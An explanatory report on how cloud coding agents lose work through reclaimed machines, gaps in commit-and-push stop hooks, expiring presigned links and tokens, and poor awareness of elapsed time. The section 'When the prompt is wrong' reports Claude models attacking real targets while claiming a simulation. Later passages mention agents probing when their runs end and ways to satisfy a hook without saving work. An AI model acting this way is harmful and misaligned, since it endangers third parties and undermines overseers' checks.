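|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Restored | None needed |
| Tracking of tasks still running on a connector | Restored | None needed |
| Shell commands that were still running | Stopped | Names the commands |
| Subagents (helpers with their own context window) | Stopped, though Claude can resume some of them | Names the subagents and which ones it can resume |
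| Tasks and loops that Claude scheduled within the session | Gone | None described |
| Uncommitted files | In neither list | None described |

The connector tasks can continue because they run on someone else's server. The scheduled tasks are easier to lose without noticing. If Claude promises to check a build again in an hour and the machine shuts down first, the check never happens, and the user has to ask Claude to schedule it again.

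The documentation's list of what Claude Code does not restore includes background work but not uncommitted edits. The phrase "fresh VM" suggests that those edits are lost, because new machines start from a clone, but the documentation doesn't rule out Anthropic attaching the old disk to the new machine. The September 2026 version, Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, has the same gap. Oikon (2025), in *Deep Dive into Claude Code on the Web Specifications*, inspected running sessions in November 2025 and updated the results on 8 January 2026. The inspection found a 30-gigabyte disk with the repository under /home/user, but didn't cover what happens to that disk after the machine is reclaimed.

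Other documentation is clearer about what survives. Anthropic tells companies that run Claude Code sessions on their own machines that uncommitted changes to tracked files don't survive. Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*, which covers a similar coding product, lists build artefacts as deleted with the sandbox unless someone has committed them to GitHub. Mistral also doesn't let users resume an inactive session once its sandbox is gone, so an old conversation never continues on a new machine.

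An agent in a reopened Claude Code session can check whether its earlier environment survived by looking for a file it remembers writing. It should assume that uncommitted files will be lost when the environment is reclaimed.

### The order to commit and push

Oikon also recorded the text that Anthropic adds to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. When a task involves changing code, Claude must make the changes, commit them and push them to a named branch. It may not push to any other branch without explicit permission. If a push fails because of a network error, Claude should retry up to four times, waiting 2, 4, 8 and then 16 seconds. The waits total 30 seconds, so a longer outage can leave a finished commit unpushed on the machine.

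The recorded text gives no reason for any of this. It doesn't mention that the machine is temporary or that Anthropic reclaims it when the session is idle. An agent can therefore follow the instructions and still be unable to predict which of its files will survive.

Leaving out the reason also limits what the agent can work out. Suppose Claude builds a small database under /tmp while answering a request for new code. The instruction to push covers the code but doesn't suggest that the database needs saving too. An agent that knew the machine would disappear could infer this, or at least ask the user whether the database matters.

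Oikon noticed that Claude commits and pushes immediately after making changes, and attributes this to the stop hook. But the system prompt also contains an instruction to do this, so the observation doesn't separate the effects of the prompt and the hook. Running some sessions with only the prompt and others with only the hook would show how much each contributes.

### The stop hook, branch by branch

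The hook that Oikon recorded is a short shell script, which the scaffold runs whenever Claude finishes responding. If the script exits with code 0, the turn ends. If it exits with code 2, Claude receives the script's message and has to continue. The checks run in this order:

1. If Claude is already continuing because a stop hook sent it back, let the turn end.
2. If the current directory is not in a Git repository, let the turn end.
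3. If a tracked file has changes that Claude hasn't committed, send Claude back to commit and push.
4. If there are new files that Git doesn't yet track, send Claude back to commit and push. This check skips files that match the repository's ignore rules.
5. If the current branch exists on the remote, count the local commits that the remote branch lacks. If there are any, send Claude back to push.
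6. If the branch doesn't exist on the remote, count the commits that the remote's default branch lacks, and again send Claude back if there are any.
7. Otherwise, let the turn end.

Suppose Claude has been speeding up an online shop's checkout code. It has pushed its branch once. Since then, it has committed a change to tax.py, edited cart.py without committing, and written a new test, test_cart.py. It has also saved timing results in a Git-ignored folder and a log in /tmp.

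When Claude tries to finish, step 3 of the hook finds the edit to cart.py and exits at once with a message about uncommitted changes. The hook doesn't reach the checks for new files or unpushed commits, and the message doesn't name any files. If Claude runs "git commit -a" and pushes, the commit includes only files that Git already tracks. Claude then tries to finish again, and step 1 of the hook allows it to.

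| Item | Can the hook detect it? | Where it is when the turn ends |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to cart.py | Yes, in step 3 | GitHub |
| Earlier commit to tax.py | Yes, in step 5, which the script didn't reach | GitHub, because the push included it |
| New file test_cart.py | Yes, in step 4, which the script didn't reach | Only on the machine |
| Ignored timing results | No | Only on the machine |
| Log in /tmp | No | Only on the machine |

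The new test is left behind even though the script has a check for this case. If Claude had run "git add -A" first, Git would have included the test. A message that listed the unsaved files would make the mistake less likely.

Step 1 stops the hook from sending Claude back indefinitely when a push can never succeed, for example because GitHub has refused the credential. Letting every second attempt through is a crude way to do this. The script could instead record the state of the repository and prompt again only if that state had changed since the last attempt. In the example, the commit would have changed the state, so the hook would have run again and found the test.

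### Work the hook misses

Ignored files are probably the most common gap in the hook's check. Developers tell Git to ignore files that are large, private or easy to regenerate, such as datasets, local settings and build output. For an ordinary code change, losing them does little harm. But if the user asked for a benchmark and the results are in an ignored folder, the hook will pass even though the repository lacks those results. The hook also misses files outside the repository, because Git only checks files inside it.

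The hook can also miss unpushed commits. Git normally records new commits on a named branch, but an agent that checks out an old commit to find when a bug appeared is not on any branch, a state called a detached HEAD. If the agent commits a fix there, the script finds no branch name and skips both checks for unpushed commits. The files are all committed, so the turn ends with the fix stored only on the machine.

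When Git can't compare the local commits with the remote ones, the script sets the number of unpushed commits to zero. This can happen in step 6 if the local repository has no record of the remote's default branch. An agent with five unpushed commits would then pass the check. The script would be safer if it prompted the agent whenever the comparison failed.

Even a successful comparison uses the machine's local record of the remote, which Git updates when it fetches or pushes. If a colleague has deleted the branch on GitHub since the last update, the script still counts the commits as pushed. It also checks only the current branch, so it misses unpushed commits on other local branches. It misses stashed changes too, so an agent could satisfy the hook by running "git stash", even though its edits would still be only on the machine.

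The hook checks the repository at the end of a turn, so it can't help if the machine fails during one, as happened to durden's import at Cursor. It also doesn't run if Anthropic reclaims the machine while Claude waits for the user to approve a connector call. A background job may keep writing results after the repository has passed the check. On self-hosted machines, Anthropic treats a session as idle when its turn has ended and only background tasks remain, so the scaffold can release the session before the job finishes.

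A user who checks the session's list of changed files against their request could overlook a file that exists only on the machine. According to Anthropic, before Claude's first push the list includes Claude's own edits but not changes made by commands it ran, such as a code formatter. After a push, the list shows the pushed commits but not later changes.

### The newer script for self-hosted machines

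Anthropic's cloud sessions were still running a stop hook of this kind in November 2026. Companies that host sessions themselves have to install one, because the runner (the program that starts sessions on their machines) doesn't include it. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Customize sessions in self-hosted environments* includes a reference script that fixes some of the problems in the earlier script.

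When HEAD is detached, the August script gives Claude an instruction to create a branch and push it. The script also has a new way of counting unpushed commits: it counts a commit if Claude's current commit includes it but no known remote branch or recent fetch does. By default, the self-hosted runner prepares a repository without any record of the remote's branches, so the older script's comparison would have failed there and its count would have been zero. When a repository has no remote, the August script outputs nothing, whereas the older one could instruct Claude to push even though that was impossible.

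The August script still ignores the same files, checks only inside the repository, lets the second attempt through, and counts a failed comparison as zero. It also has a new gap, because it skips everything uncommitted in the .claude folder, where operators' settings and Claude Code's temporary records are stored. Anthropic advises users to commit their own skills, which are reusable instructions for Claude, to that folder so that cloud sessions can load them. If a user asks Claude to write a skill there and Claude forgets to commit it, the hook won't report it.

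By November, Anthropic had replaced the August script. The new version no longer prompts Claude about uncommitted files in a submodule (a repository nested inside another), which leaves that work only on the machine's disk. It checks whether the parent repository records a new submodule commit, but not whether Claude has pushed that commit, so the parent can refer to a commit that nobody else can fetch.

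The change seems to be for security. The hook runs outside the sandbox that contains Claude's shell commands, and some Git features can start a program named in the repository's settings. The new script avoids some of those features to reduce the risk that a file written during the session could start a program outside the sandbox.

According to the November documentation, the hook guarantees little. It prompts Claude at most once per turn, and the turn ends even if the commit or push fails. If the check exceeds the default ten-second limit, which can happen with a large repository, the turn ends without a prompt.

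For self-hosted machines, Anthropic also describes a script that saves work without the agent's help. It runs after Claude exits and before the runner clears the workspace, and Anthropic calls it the "only chance to save uncommitted work". The August example commits any uncommitted changes and pushes them to a rescue branch named after the session. But it skips any repository with no uncommitted changes, even if it has commits that Claude never pushed. The script can't run if the machine loses power or the cloud provider takes the machine back, so Anthropic suggests also saving periodically during the session.

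A rescued branch helps a resumed session only if the agent finds it. When a session is waiting for the user to answer a prompt, the runner releases it before running the rescue script, so if the user replies quickly, the session can resume on another machine before the rescue branch exists. An agent that looked for the branch then would wrongly conclude that nobody had saved the work.

### What the restart notice adds

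The restart notice addresses the mismatch between conversation and machine that probably misled durden's agent at Cursor. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote in its documentation only that subagents and shell commands don't come back after a restart. By late November, it had added that Claude Code tells Claude which ones stopped. The software may have changed earlier than the documentation.

The notice works differently from the prompt and the hook.

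| | System prompt | Stop hook | Restart notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Claude receives it | At the start | When it tries to finish with unsaved changes | After the user reopens the session |
| What it covers | Changes to the repository | Uncommitted or unpushed work in the repository | Commands and subagents that stopped |
| Based on the actual state of the session? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it prevent a loss? | Yes | Yes, if the machine lasts until the turn ends | No, but it can start a repair |

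Of the three, only the restart notice includes information about what has survived. Claude receives it before waiting for a process that no longer exists or messaging a helper that has stopped. Claude still has to decide what to do next. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to rerun the commands they still need. This is sensible because a command may have had effects before it stopped, so rerunning an import, for example, could send some records twice.

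Anthropic doesn't describe a notice about files. If a message lists two stopped commands but doesn't mention the disk, Claude could assume that its uncommitted edits are still there. A careful agent would infer from the message that the machine is new and check whether the edits survived. Anthropic has published no measurement of how often Claude checks. An agent may also act on a notice and still fail to recover, as in May and colleagues' experiment with surviving variables.

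On self-hosted machines, an agent can also make the opposite mistake. According to Anthropic's guide to running these machines, when a runner stops a session, it sends no stop signal to a process that outlived the shell command that started it, such as a web server. If the operator reuses the machine, the server may still be running when the next session starts, and an agent that assumes the machine is clean may start a second server. Anthropic recommends destroying the container after each session, which ends the process and makes that assumption correct.

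### When the user doesn't want a commit

An instruction to push can save work that the user wanted to keep out of Git. In the forum thread *Web UI triggered self hosting agent inconsistency*, a Cursor user described a workflow of about five phases, each run by a different subagent, in which only the last phase was supposed to commit. When the user started the workflow from Cursor's web interface, subagents in earlier phases tended to commit despite explicit instructions not to commit or push. The user had never seen this in Cursor's command-line tool or editor.

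A reply in the thread confirmed that the system prompt for cloud agents, unlike the one for local agents, encourages them to commit and push when they finish. A cloud agent has to push a branch to return its result to the user. Cursor had no setting to turn off this prompting.

The contrast with the local tools is fairly good evidence that the built-in prompt caused the commits, but not that the subagents understood how long their machine would last. An agent that knew why it was supposed to push might have noticed that an early phase had nothing to deliver yet, or told the user that the work would be at risk until the last phase. A subagent with only a general rule to push finished work could easily treat the end of its own phase as the end of the job.

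The reply suggested forbidding specific commands, such as "git add", "git commit" and "git push", and telling the agent to stop and report if it thinks a commit is needed. According to the reply, the model may give a polite request less weight than the system prompt. It also suggested having the last phase produce a patch (a file of changes the user can apply) or running the workflow locally.

These workarounds give the user control over the Git history but increase the risk of losing work. If no phase may commit until the end, the output of the first four phases exists only on the cloud machine and would be lost with it. Pushing temporary commits to a separate branch would protect the work without cluttering the final history, but it would not suit a user who objects to sending unfinished code to GitHub.

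Claude Code's hook can create the same conflict. Any new file that isn't ignored triggers it, including a log or a temporary script, so Claude may commit clutter to clear the prompt. But the hook prompts only once per turn, so Claude can decline and finish on its second attempt, which lets it respect a user's request for no commits. The same limit leads to the lost file in the checkout example.

### When the prompt is wrong

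An instruction about the environment can also be false. Anthropic assessed four incidents in 2026 in which prompts for cybersecurity evaluations told Claude models that they had no internet access, although a configuration error had left it open. Clear signs that the internet was real did not reliably correct the models. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack only when it later recognised the mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Anthropic first said that the models believed their targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's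 stated beliefs, and that the models' reasoning favoured conclusions that let them continue the task. A model can therefore accept a false line in a prompt despite strong evidence against it, especially when accepting it lets the model carry on. If a prompt wrongly described a disk as permanent, an agent trying to finish its task would have a similar reason to accept the claim, because it could then skip saving its files elsewhere.

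## Links, files and access tokens that stop working

An agent can save a file in time and still fail to deliver it, because the reader needs an address that works from outside the agent's machine. In early 2026, Cursor launched a feature that let its cloud agents operate a screen, take screenshots and record videos of their work. Users expected the screenshots and videos to appear on the pull request, the GitHub page where colleagues review a proposed change, but several reported in the forum thread *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR* that nothing appeared there.

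One user, neals, had trouble even in Cursor's own web interface, and listed four patterns of mistaken attachments.

| What the agent put in its summary | What the reader could open |
|---|---|
| A statement that it had recorded a video or taken a screenshot | Nothing, because the summary contained no reference to the file |
| A "recording_ref" tag with a file path inside | Nothing, because the tag did not turn into a video player |
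| A link or file reference | Nothing, because the reference was broken |
| The name of an mp4 file | Nothing, because a name alone gives no location |

In one example, the tag pointed to a video in /opt/cursor/artifacts, a directory on the agent's machine, and described the contents in detail. A colleague's browser can't open a path on that machine, even while the machine is running. So unlike an expired link, the reference never worked for the reader. A Cursor employee replied that the tag didn't look like something the agent should be using.

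Nobody asked the agent what it expected the reader to see. It may have assumed that the interface would turn the path into a player, which would be a mistake about the interface rather than about how long the machine lasts. If it checked its work by listing the directory, it would have found the file. A better check is to open the reference from outside the machine without the agent's credentials.

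The agent did not cause the missing attachments on GitHub. The user who started the thread had tried both the "Artifacts" and the "Links" setting for posting to pull requests. Staff first called the problem a known issue, then explained that Cursor did not yet support posting screenshots to GitHub, so people could view them only inside Cursor. Another user's upload had been "waiting" for about 20 minutes, which staff treated as a separate fault.

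### How a presigned URL works

Agents often deliver files through a storage service such as Amazon's S3. The files there are usually private, but an agent can use a presigned URL to let a reader download one without giving away its credentials. According to Cloudflare's *Presigned URLs*, which describes an S3-compatible service, the program that creates the link specifies one file, one permitted operation and how long the link works. It then signs these details with its secret key and adds the signature to the URL.

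The signed link contains the signature, an identifier for the credential, the time of signing and the number of seconds the link should remain valid. When someone opens it, the storage service returns the file if the signature is valid and the link has not expired. Anyone who has the link can use it as often as they like until it expires.

The program creates the link without contacting the storage service, so it gets no error even if the credential behind the link is about to expire. A link can be set to last from one second to seven days. Amazon's command-line tool defaults to one hour, according to AWS's *presign*.

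The duration chosen for a presigned link is only an upper limit. According to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, a link signed with a temporary credential stops working when that credential expires, even if the link's own expiry time is later. It also stops working if someone revokes, deletes or deactivates the credential.

Suppose an agent needs to give a colleague a link that lasts the rest of the working day, so it sets the duration to seven hours (25,200 seconds). The storage service accepts this because the maximum is 604,800 seconds. The agent signs the link with a one-hour temporary credential that it received at 14:00, as in an example in AWS's *Amazon STS examples using Amazon CLI*.

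| Time of signing | Expiry according to the link | Actual expiry | Time the link works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 21:00 | 15:00 | 60 minutes |
| 14:40 | 21:40 | 15:00 | 20 minutes |
| 14:55 | 21:55 | 15:00 | 5 minutes |

Agents usually create links signed with temporary credentials at the end of a task, when much of the credential's lifetime has already passed. A link that an agent signs at 14:40 will work when the agent opens it at 14:41, but a colleague who opens it at 15:10, after the credential has expired, will get an error.

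The agent could read the signing time and duration from the address and work out 21:40, but the real deadline isn't in the address. A link signed with a temporary AWS credential contains a session token parameter, a sign that the link may stop working sooner. AWS provides the expiry time when it issues the credential, so the agent or its scaffold has to look it up there before telling the reader how long the link will work.

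People make this mistake too. AWS has a support article, *Why does the presigned URL for my Amazon S3 bucket expire*, for developers whose links expire early. In the forum thread *token expires in presigned url*, one developer found that the credential had come from the role attached to a machine, and another asked how to find out when such a credential would expire. AWS says these credentials typically last six hours, so a seven-hour link would expire an hour early even if it were signed with a new one.

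Signing with a permanent key would let the link last up to seven days. But if the sandbox signs the link, it needs access to the key, and code the agent has just written could leak it. No published incident appears to involve an agent sharing a signed link that expired before the reader opened it. The example shows how the storage service behaves, but how often agents misjudge this is unknown.

### Temporary links in lasting records

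A pull request can stay on GitHub for years, and people return to old ones to find out why someone made a change. A presigned URL lasts at most seven days, so even a correctly signed one in a pull request will eventually stop working.

A stable address avoids the problem because it identifies the file without itself granting permission to download it. Ellipsis' *How to add screenshots to every pull request* describes both kinds of link for the company's coding agents. The agent uploads a screenshot before its sandbox disappears and gets back an address containing the image's identifier. Members of the organisation can open this address after logging in, and anyone else gets a "not found" error. A program that requests the image's record also receives a presigned download link, which expires after 60 seconds.

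The download link expires after 60 seconds, which does no harm to a program that can request a new one whenever it needs the file. But the record of an image includes this link, and if an agent copied it into a pull request, almost no reviewer could open it in time. Ellipsis' example instructions tell agents to post the stable address from the upload response instead.

The S3 website also creates a link only when the user clicks the download button, according to AWS's *Appendix A*, a guide to how Amazon's services use presigned URLs. The link lasts five minutes, but each click creates a new one, so the user never has to know about the limit.

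Stable addresses can also stop working. Ellipsis lets an account hold 50 images at a time, and deleting an image breaks its address. If an agent reached the limit and deleted old images to make room, it would break the screenshots in old pull requests. Because these addresses require a login, GitHub can't show the images on the page, and reviewers have to click through. A presigned link is easier to share, but anyone who obtains it can download the file, which is a good reason to make it expire quickly.

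Documentation can lead an agent to make the wrong choice. Fullstory's *Artifacts* describes a test feature that lets agents upload screenshots and reports. It advises storing each file's identifier as well as its link, because a tool can later generate a fresh link from the identifier. But its suggested uses include pasting the temporary link into a pull request or embedding it as an image in a ticket. An agent that followed those examples exactly would produce a record that looked complete at first but later had broken images. Including the identifier next to the link would at least let a later agent recover the file.

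### Tokens that expire before the work is finished

A token that expires too soon can prevent delivery altogether. Many services connect to GitHub as an "app" that a user installs on a repository, and GitHub gives the app an installation token that lasts one hour. In *Do not attempt to revoke token if it already expired*, mithunpandey (2023) reported trouble with jobs that ran for about three hours, and a maintainer of the software replied that "there is no way to extend that".

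The best example of the damage comes from an ordinary build with no agent involved. A developer in the thread *Github token lifetime?* used the same script on two machines to upload a finished program to S3 and post a link to it on the pull request. The Mac build took half an hour and worked. The PC build took 75 minutes and failed with the error "Bad credentials". The PC build worked again when the developer skipped some of the longer steps so that it finished within an hour.

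The rejected request was the comment on GitHub, and the script was written to upload the program first, so the program may have been in storage without anyone receiving the link. Someone later pointed out in the thread that, according to GitHub's current documentation, the built-in token for such jobs expires when the job ends. The one-hour limit still matters for an agent service that creates installation tokens itself.

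The consequences can be worse for a coding agent. Suppose it receives a one-hour token at 14:00, works on a fix and first tries to push at 15:15. GitHub refuses the push because the token has expired, and the work will be lost when the machine shuts down, even though the agent knew it had to push.

According to GitLab's *Composite-identity OAuth token TTL is shorter than the DAP workload timeout*, an agent's access token on GitLab's own platform lasts one hour, but its job can run for two. Git commands therefore begin to fail after roughly an hour. The failure is hard to trace because everything works at the start and short jobs finish before the token expires.

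GitLab expects jobs that pause for human input to be the most likely to fail. An agent might work for 20 minutes, wait 45 minutes for an answer and then need to push with a token that is 65 minutes old. If the agent judged the token's age by how long it had worked, it would underestimate it by 45 minutes.

GitLab's issue describes how such jobs fail but identifies no particular run. No public report appears to trace an agent's undelivered work to an expired token, although several describe similar failures. In *Background agents not able to Commit, Push, PR*, a Cursor user's agents could no longer push after two or three prompts, leaving their changes inaccessible, but the cause is unclear. In *Github PAT token not found*, Simonb1 (2026) described a Microsoft agent that found and fixed a bug but could not log in to create a branch. A credential file was missing, and supplying the token in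 the session solved the problem.

In *Background agent forgot about got remote access*, a Cursor agent running GPT-5 insisted during a long session that it had no access to the remote repository, and refused to run a push when the user asked for one. Staff suspected that the agent had lost its permissions. But the user also mentioned that GitHub had been rejecting automatic pushes because of a conflict, so the agent may have mistaken those rejections for a loss of access. Running the push would have produced an error message that helped to identify the cause.

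### Three ways to keep access

The most direct remedy is to replace the token before it expires. Cursor does this whenever the agent uses Git, according to a staff reply in *Cursor Cloud GitHub Auth Broken After Token Expiration*, from July 2026, but not when a user types commands into the machine's terminal. The user in that thread tried to push by hand and failed because the token had expired. Logging in to GitHub again succeeded but didn't help, because Cursor had written the old token into the address that Git used, so Git did not use the new login.

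An agent could make the same mistake, because a successful login would seem to prove that it had access even though the next push would still use the expired token. An agent's long background script might also fail if it pushes at the end and the agent is idle until then, though the thread doesn't cover that case. Staff's simplest advice was to send the agent any message, because its next turn would refresh the token.

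A new token has to reach the program that uses it. In *fix(cloud-agent-next): refresh generic git credentials*, eshurakov found that the coding service cloud-agent-next could accept a new token from a follow-up message and then discard it, so the workspace could keep using the expired one. A refresh can also fail because of network trouble, which CNOE's *GitHub App Authentication for the GitHub Agent* (2026) lists as a cause. CNOE's software tries again the next time the agent calls GitHub. Some tokens are easier to refresh than others. According to GitHub's *token expiration and revocation*, a token that an app holds on behalf of a user lasts eight hours by default and comes with a second token for renewing it.

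Pushing early, as Cursor's staff advised in *Cloud agent error*, reduces how much work is lost but doesn't extend access. In the 75-minute example, an agent that pushes every 20 minutes succeeds at 14:20 and 14:40 but fails at 15:00. GitHub has the work up to 14:40 but not the last 35 minutes. The failed push also alerts the agent to the problem 15 minutes earlier than if it had pushed only at the end.

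A proxy keeps the token off the agent's machine. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on the company's servers. Git commands on the machine go to a proxy, which adds the credential and forwards the request to GitHub. Because the token never reaches the machine, the agent can't leak it, and nobody has to deliver a new one there when it expires.

| Approach | Result of the 75-minute job | What can still go wrong |
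|---|---|---|
| One push at the end | GitHub refuses the push | The machine holds the only copy |
| A push every 20 minutes | The first 40 minutes of work are safe | Later work, and the pull request itself, still need a valid token |
| A new token after 50 minutes | The final push succeeds | The new token may not reach the program that needs it |
| A proxy with a valid credential | The final push succeeds | The user may withdraw access, and the proxy covers only the services behind it |

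With a refresh or a proxy, the agent needs to know less, because other software deals with the expiry.

GitLab considered two further options. It could shorten the job limit to fit within the token's life, which takes little work but rules out long jobs, or issue a separate credential that lasts as long as the job. Its security team preferred to keep tokens short-lived if GitLab built a way to refresh them. A stolen one-hour token is useful to an attacker for at most an hour, so extending its life would make jobs less likely to outlast their tokens but give an attacker more time to use a stolen one.

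### Do agents notice that time has passed?

If the surrounding software does not renew a link or token, the agent has to judge whether it still works. To do that, it needs the time the link or token was issued, how long it lasts and the current time. A language model has no internal clock. It can run a command that prints the time or infer it from timestamps in its context, but it has to take the initiative to do so.

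Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models take elapsed time into account when nobody mentions it. They wrote conversations in 76 settings, from the radius of a planet to live share prices. In each, the agent looks something up, and the user later asks a question that depends on the result. The agent can answer from what it already has or look it up again. Every conversation came in three versions that differed only in the gap before the last question. The gap was about three seconds, three minutes or three hours for share prices, and ranged from minutes to months for facts that rarely change.

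At least five people judged each version, and the experimenters kept the 3,016 versions for which the judges clearly favored one answer. They scored each model by averaging how often it looked again when people thought it should and how often it didn't look again when people thought it shouldn't. A model that always looks again gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

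Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. The timestamps made most models look things up more often, whether the information they had was stale or fresh, so they became more cautious but not much better at telling the two apart. Stating the gap outright, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most a few points, so the difficulty was not in calculating the elapsed time.

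The models seem to have mostly overlooked the time. Six versions of Qwen3 mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces. Models also looked things up more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, so they may have been judging time by the number of turns. An agent that does this would reuse an old access token without checking it after one long command, but would check a new one after many quick steps.

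A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Training worked much better. Cheng and colleagues trained five small models on some of the settings, and all five improved greatly on settings they had not seen. However, the test measures agreement with people's preferences about information. Token expiry is simpler because the service either accepts the token or rejects it.

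Garikaparthi (2026, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*) asked models directly about time without giving them a clock. Across 68 short tasks, GPT-5's advance estimates were typically six times too long. In 11 pairs of tasks where the one that looked harder was quicker, GPT-5 correctly picked the longer one in only two. In six longer tasks with tools, estimates were off by a factor of five to ten, and GPT-4o claimed "30 seconds" for runs that had lasted ten minutes. An agent that underestimated an access token's age by that same factor of 20 would think an hour-old token was three minutes old.

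Newer models do better when they have evidence. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its 222 tasks range from science questions to software projects. The agents had to work for a requested time, forecast how long a task would take them and, for 23 tasks, estimate afterwards how long it had taken. The "typical error" in the table is the factor by which the agent's figure was too high or too low, so 1 would be perfect.

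| Measure | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following a requested time | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical error of forecasts | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Typical error of later estimates, without time cues | About 2.6 | 5.38 | About 2.6 |

The later estimates were close to the truth when the agents could see the usual cues. Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07, compared with 5.38 once the experimenters removed timestamps and other signs of time. Switching off only the agents' tools hardly changed the estimates, so the session record contained enough evidence by itself. Every record the experimenters examined had some, such as file dates or the running time of a test. Much of the error without cues came from short science questions.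 On the other tasks without cues, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.7, which could make an hour-old token seem about 35 minutes old.

These cues may disappear in a long session. When the agent's context is compacted into a summary, the summary might include the fact that the agent has a token but omit when the token arrived. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not test summaries, but their results without cues suggest that the agent should then check a clock or a file date before estimating how much time has passed.

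Forecasts that are too long are less worrying than they look. An agent that expects a job to take 90 minutes will see that a one-hour token isn't enough, and if the job takes only 50 minutes, it has lost little by preparing. The danger comes from the roughly one-third of Fable's and Astra's forecasts that were not too long.

Whether an agent works for the requested time is weaker evidence of whether it is aware of time. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, whatever the request, and may have known that it was early or late. Astra was punctual, but in 14 of the 158 runs whose records allowed a judgement, it appeared to finish its work early and then slept until the time was up.

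Fable often thought for a long time before checking the clock, and then counted from that first check. In one Codex run with a request of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to "pace" itself, and answered after 15 minutes. An agent that timed a one-hour access token this way would overestimate the time left by however long it had been working before that first check.

Agents may also try to find out when their own run will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a September 2026 investigation by Von Arx and colleagues that reported agents using an external "heartbeat" signal to probe this. The investigators believed the agents came from internal OpenAI runs. This behaviour doesn't show whether the agents correctly worked out when their runs would end.

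*AgentTime* asks about time explicitly, whereas Cheng and colleagues' test leaves the model to consider it unprompted. Expiring tokens usually require the latter, since nobody asks the agent how old its token is just before it pushes. The improvement on direct questions therefore may not carry over to handling tokens. A suitable test would give an agent a one-hour token, delay the agent for 50 or 70 minutes and see whether it renews the token before pushing. Some runs could include a visible clock. The delay would prevent the agent from passing just by using the token immediately, as it can in *ContractBench*.

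*ChronoState* (2026) feeds elapsed time to a model through a hidden channel instead of the prompt. Ordinary software has a simpler way to handle expiry. After mithunpandey's report, the maintainers changed their program to save a token's expiry time when creating the token and to check it before each reuse. An agent with a command line could do the same by writing down the expiry time and checking the clock. But many scaffolds fetch the token before the model's first turn, and unless they pass on its expiry time, the agent has nothing to compare the clock with.

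## Keeping work outside the machine, or making the machine last

When ordinary software renews an access token, the agent doesn't have to track the token's age. Several companies have tried to make it equally unnecessary for agents to track how long their machines will last. Anthropic and Context, which both run agents for customers, treat the sandbox as disposable and store elsewhere whatever must outlast it. Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, gives the agent a machine whose disk stays until the user deletes it. All three sell the infrastructure they recommend, and none of their accounts compares how much work agents finish on disposable and persistent machines.

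An example job helps compare the designs. At 09:00 an agent starts a background process that should run until 15:00. The process works through 60,000 customer records at 10,000 an hour and writes the results to a database stored as one file on the machine's disk. At the end of each hour, it uploads the finished batch to an outside service. At 12:00 the service accepts the third batch, but the machine fails before the process records the upload in the database. The database now contains 30,000 results and a record of two uploads, while the service has three batches. Recovery requires restoring the database and restarting the process without sending the third batch again.

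### Anthropic's session log

Managed Agents is a hosted service for long-running agents that Anthropic launched in April 2026. An early version kept the session record, the scaffold and the sandbox in one container, so the whole session was lost if the container failed. Engineers also struggled to diagnose stuck sessions, because a scaffold bug, a network fault and a failed container all looked the same from outside. They couldn't freely open a shell inside the container because it often held user data.

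The later design separates the three parts. The session is a log of everything that has happened. It is stored outside the scaffold and the sandbox, and the scaffold only adds to it. The scaffold treats the sandbox as one more tool, sending it a command and getting text back. If the container fails, the scaffold reports the failure to Claude as a tool-call error. If Claude decides to retry, the service builds a new container from a standard recipe. The scaffold can also be replaced, because a new copy can fetch the log and continue from the last event.

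Anthropic reports that the change cut the median wait for the first piece of output by roughly 60%, because Claude can start before any container exists. It gives no figures for how often Claude recovers well from a dead container.

Claude at least receives an error message, which durden's agent at Cursor is not known to have received. But the message indicates only that a call failed, not which files are gone. Claude could mistake the error for a brief network fault and retry, and the second call would succeed on a machine without its files.

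In the example, the process runs in the background, so there may be no tool call under way at 12:00 to return an error. If Claude next checks at 15:00, it discovers the failure three hours late. It can then see in the log how it started the job, even if that part of the conversation has left the context window. But the log contains model calls, tool calls and their results, so it is almost no help in recovering the database if the process wrote its 30,000 rows to disk without printing them. This is an exception to the claim in Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, from June 2026, that "a whole run can be reconstructed from its session at any point".

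The current service's sandboxes are less disposable than the engineering post suggests. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes persistent file systems and sandbox state stored on Anthropic's servers, but doesn't explain whether files written just before a crash are restored. According to dsebastien's notes on Anthropic's documentation, the service keeps this state for 30 days after it creates the sandbox, however active the session is. A session resumed after that keeps its conversation but starts on a fresh sandbox.

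According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, deleting a session permanently deletes the files it produced, and a file written at the end of the last turn can take a few seconds to appear in the session's file list. A program that downloads every listed file and immediately deletes the session could therefore delete the final report before downloading it. Keeping the record with one provider also makes it harder to switch to another, and a developer quoted by InfoQ (2026) called the service "a lock in into their SDK and their format".

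### Context's rule for disposable machines

Context's *Durable agents on ephemeral compute* (2026) reduces the disposable design to one rule, "Keep nothing durable in the sandbox". Three outside systems store what has to last:

- A workflow engine records the steps of the agent's plan and which of them are complete.
- A log of events records what happens between steps, including the model's output as it appears and the agent's working memory.
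- A file store called the Drive keeps finished files.

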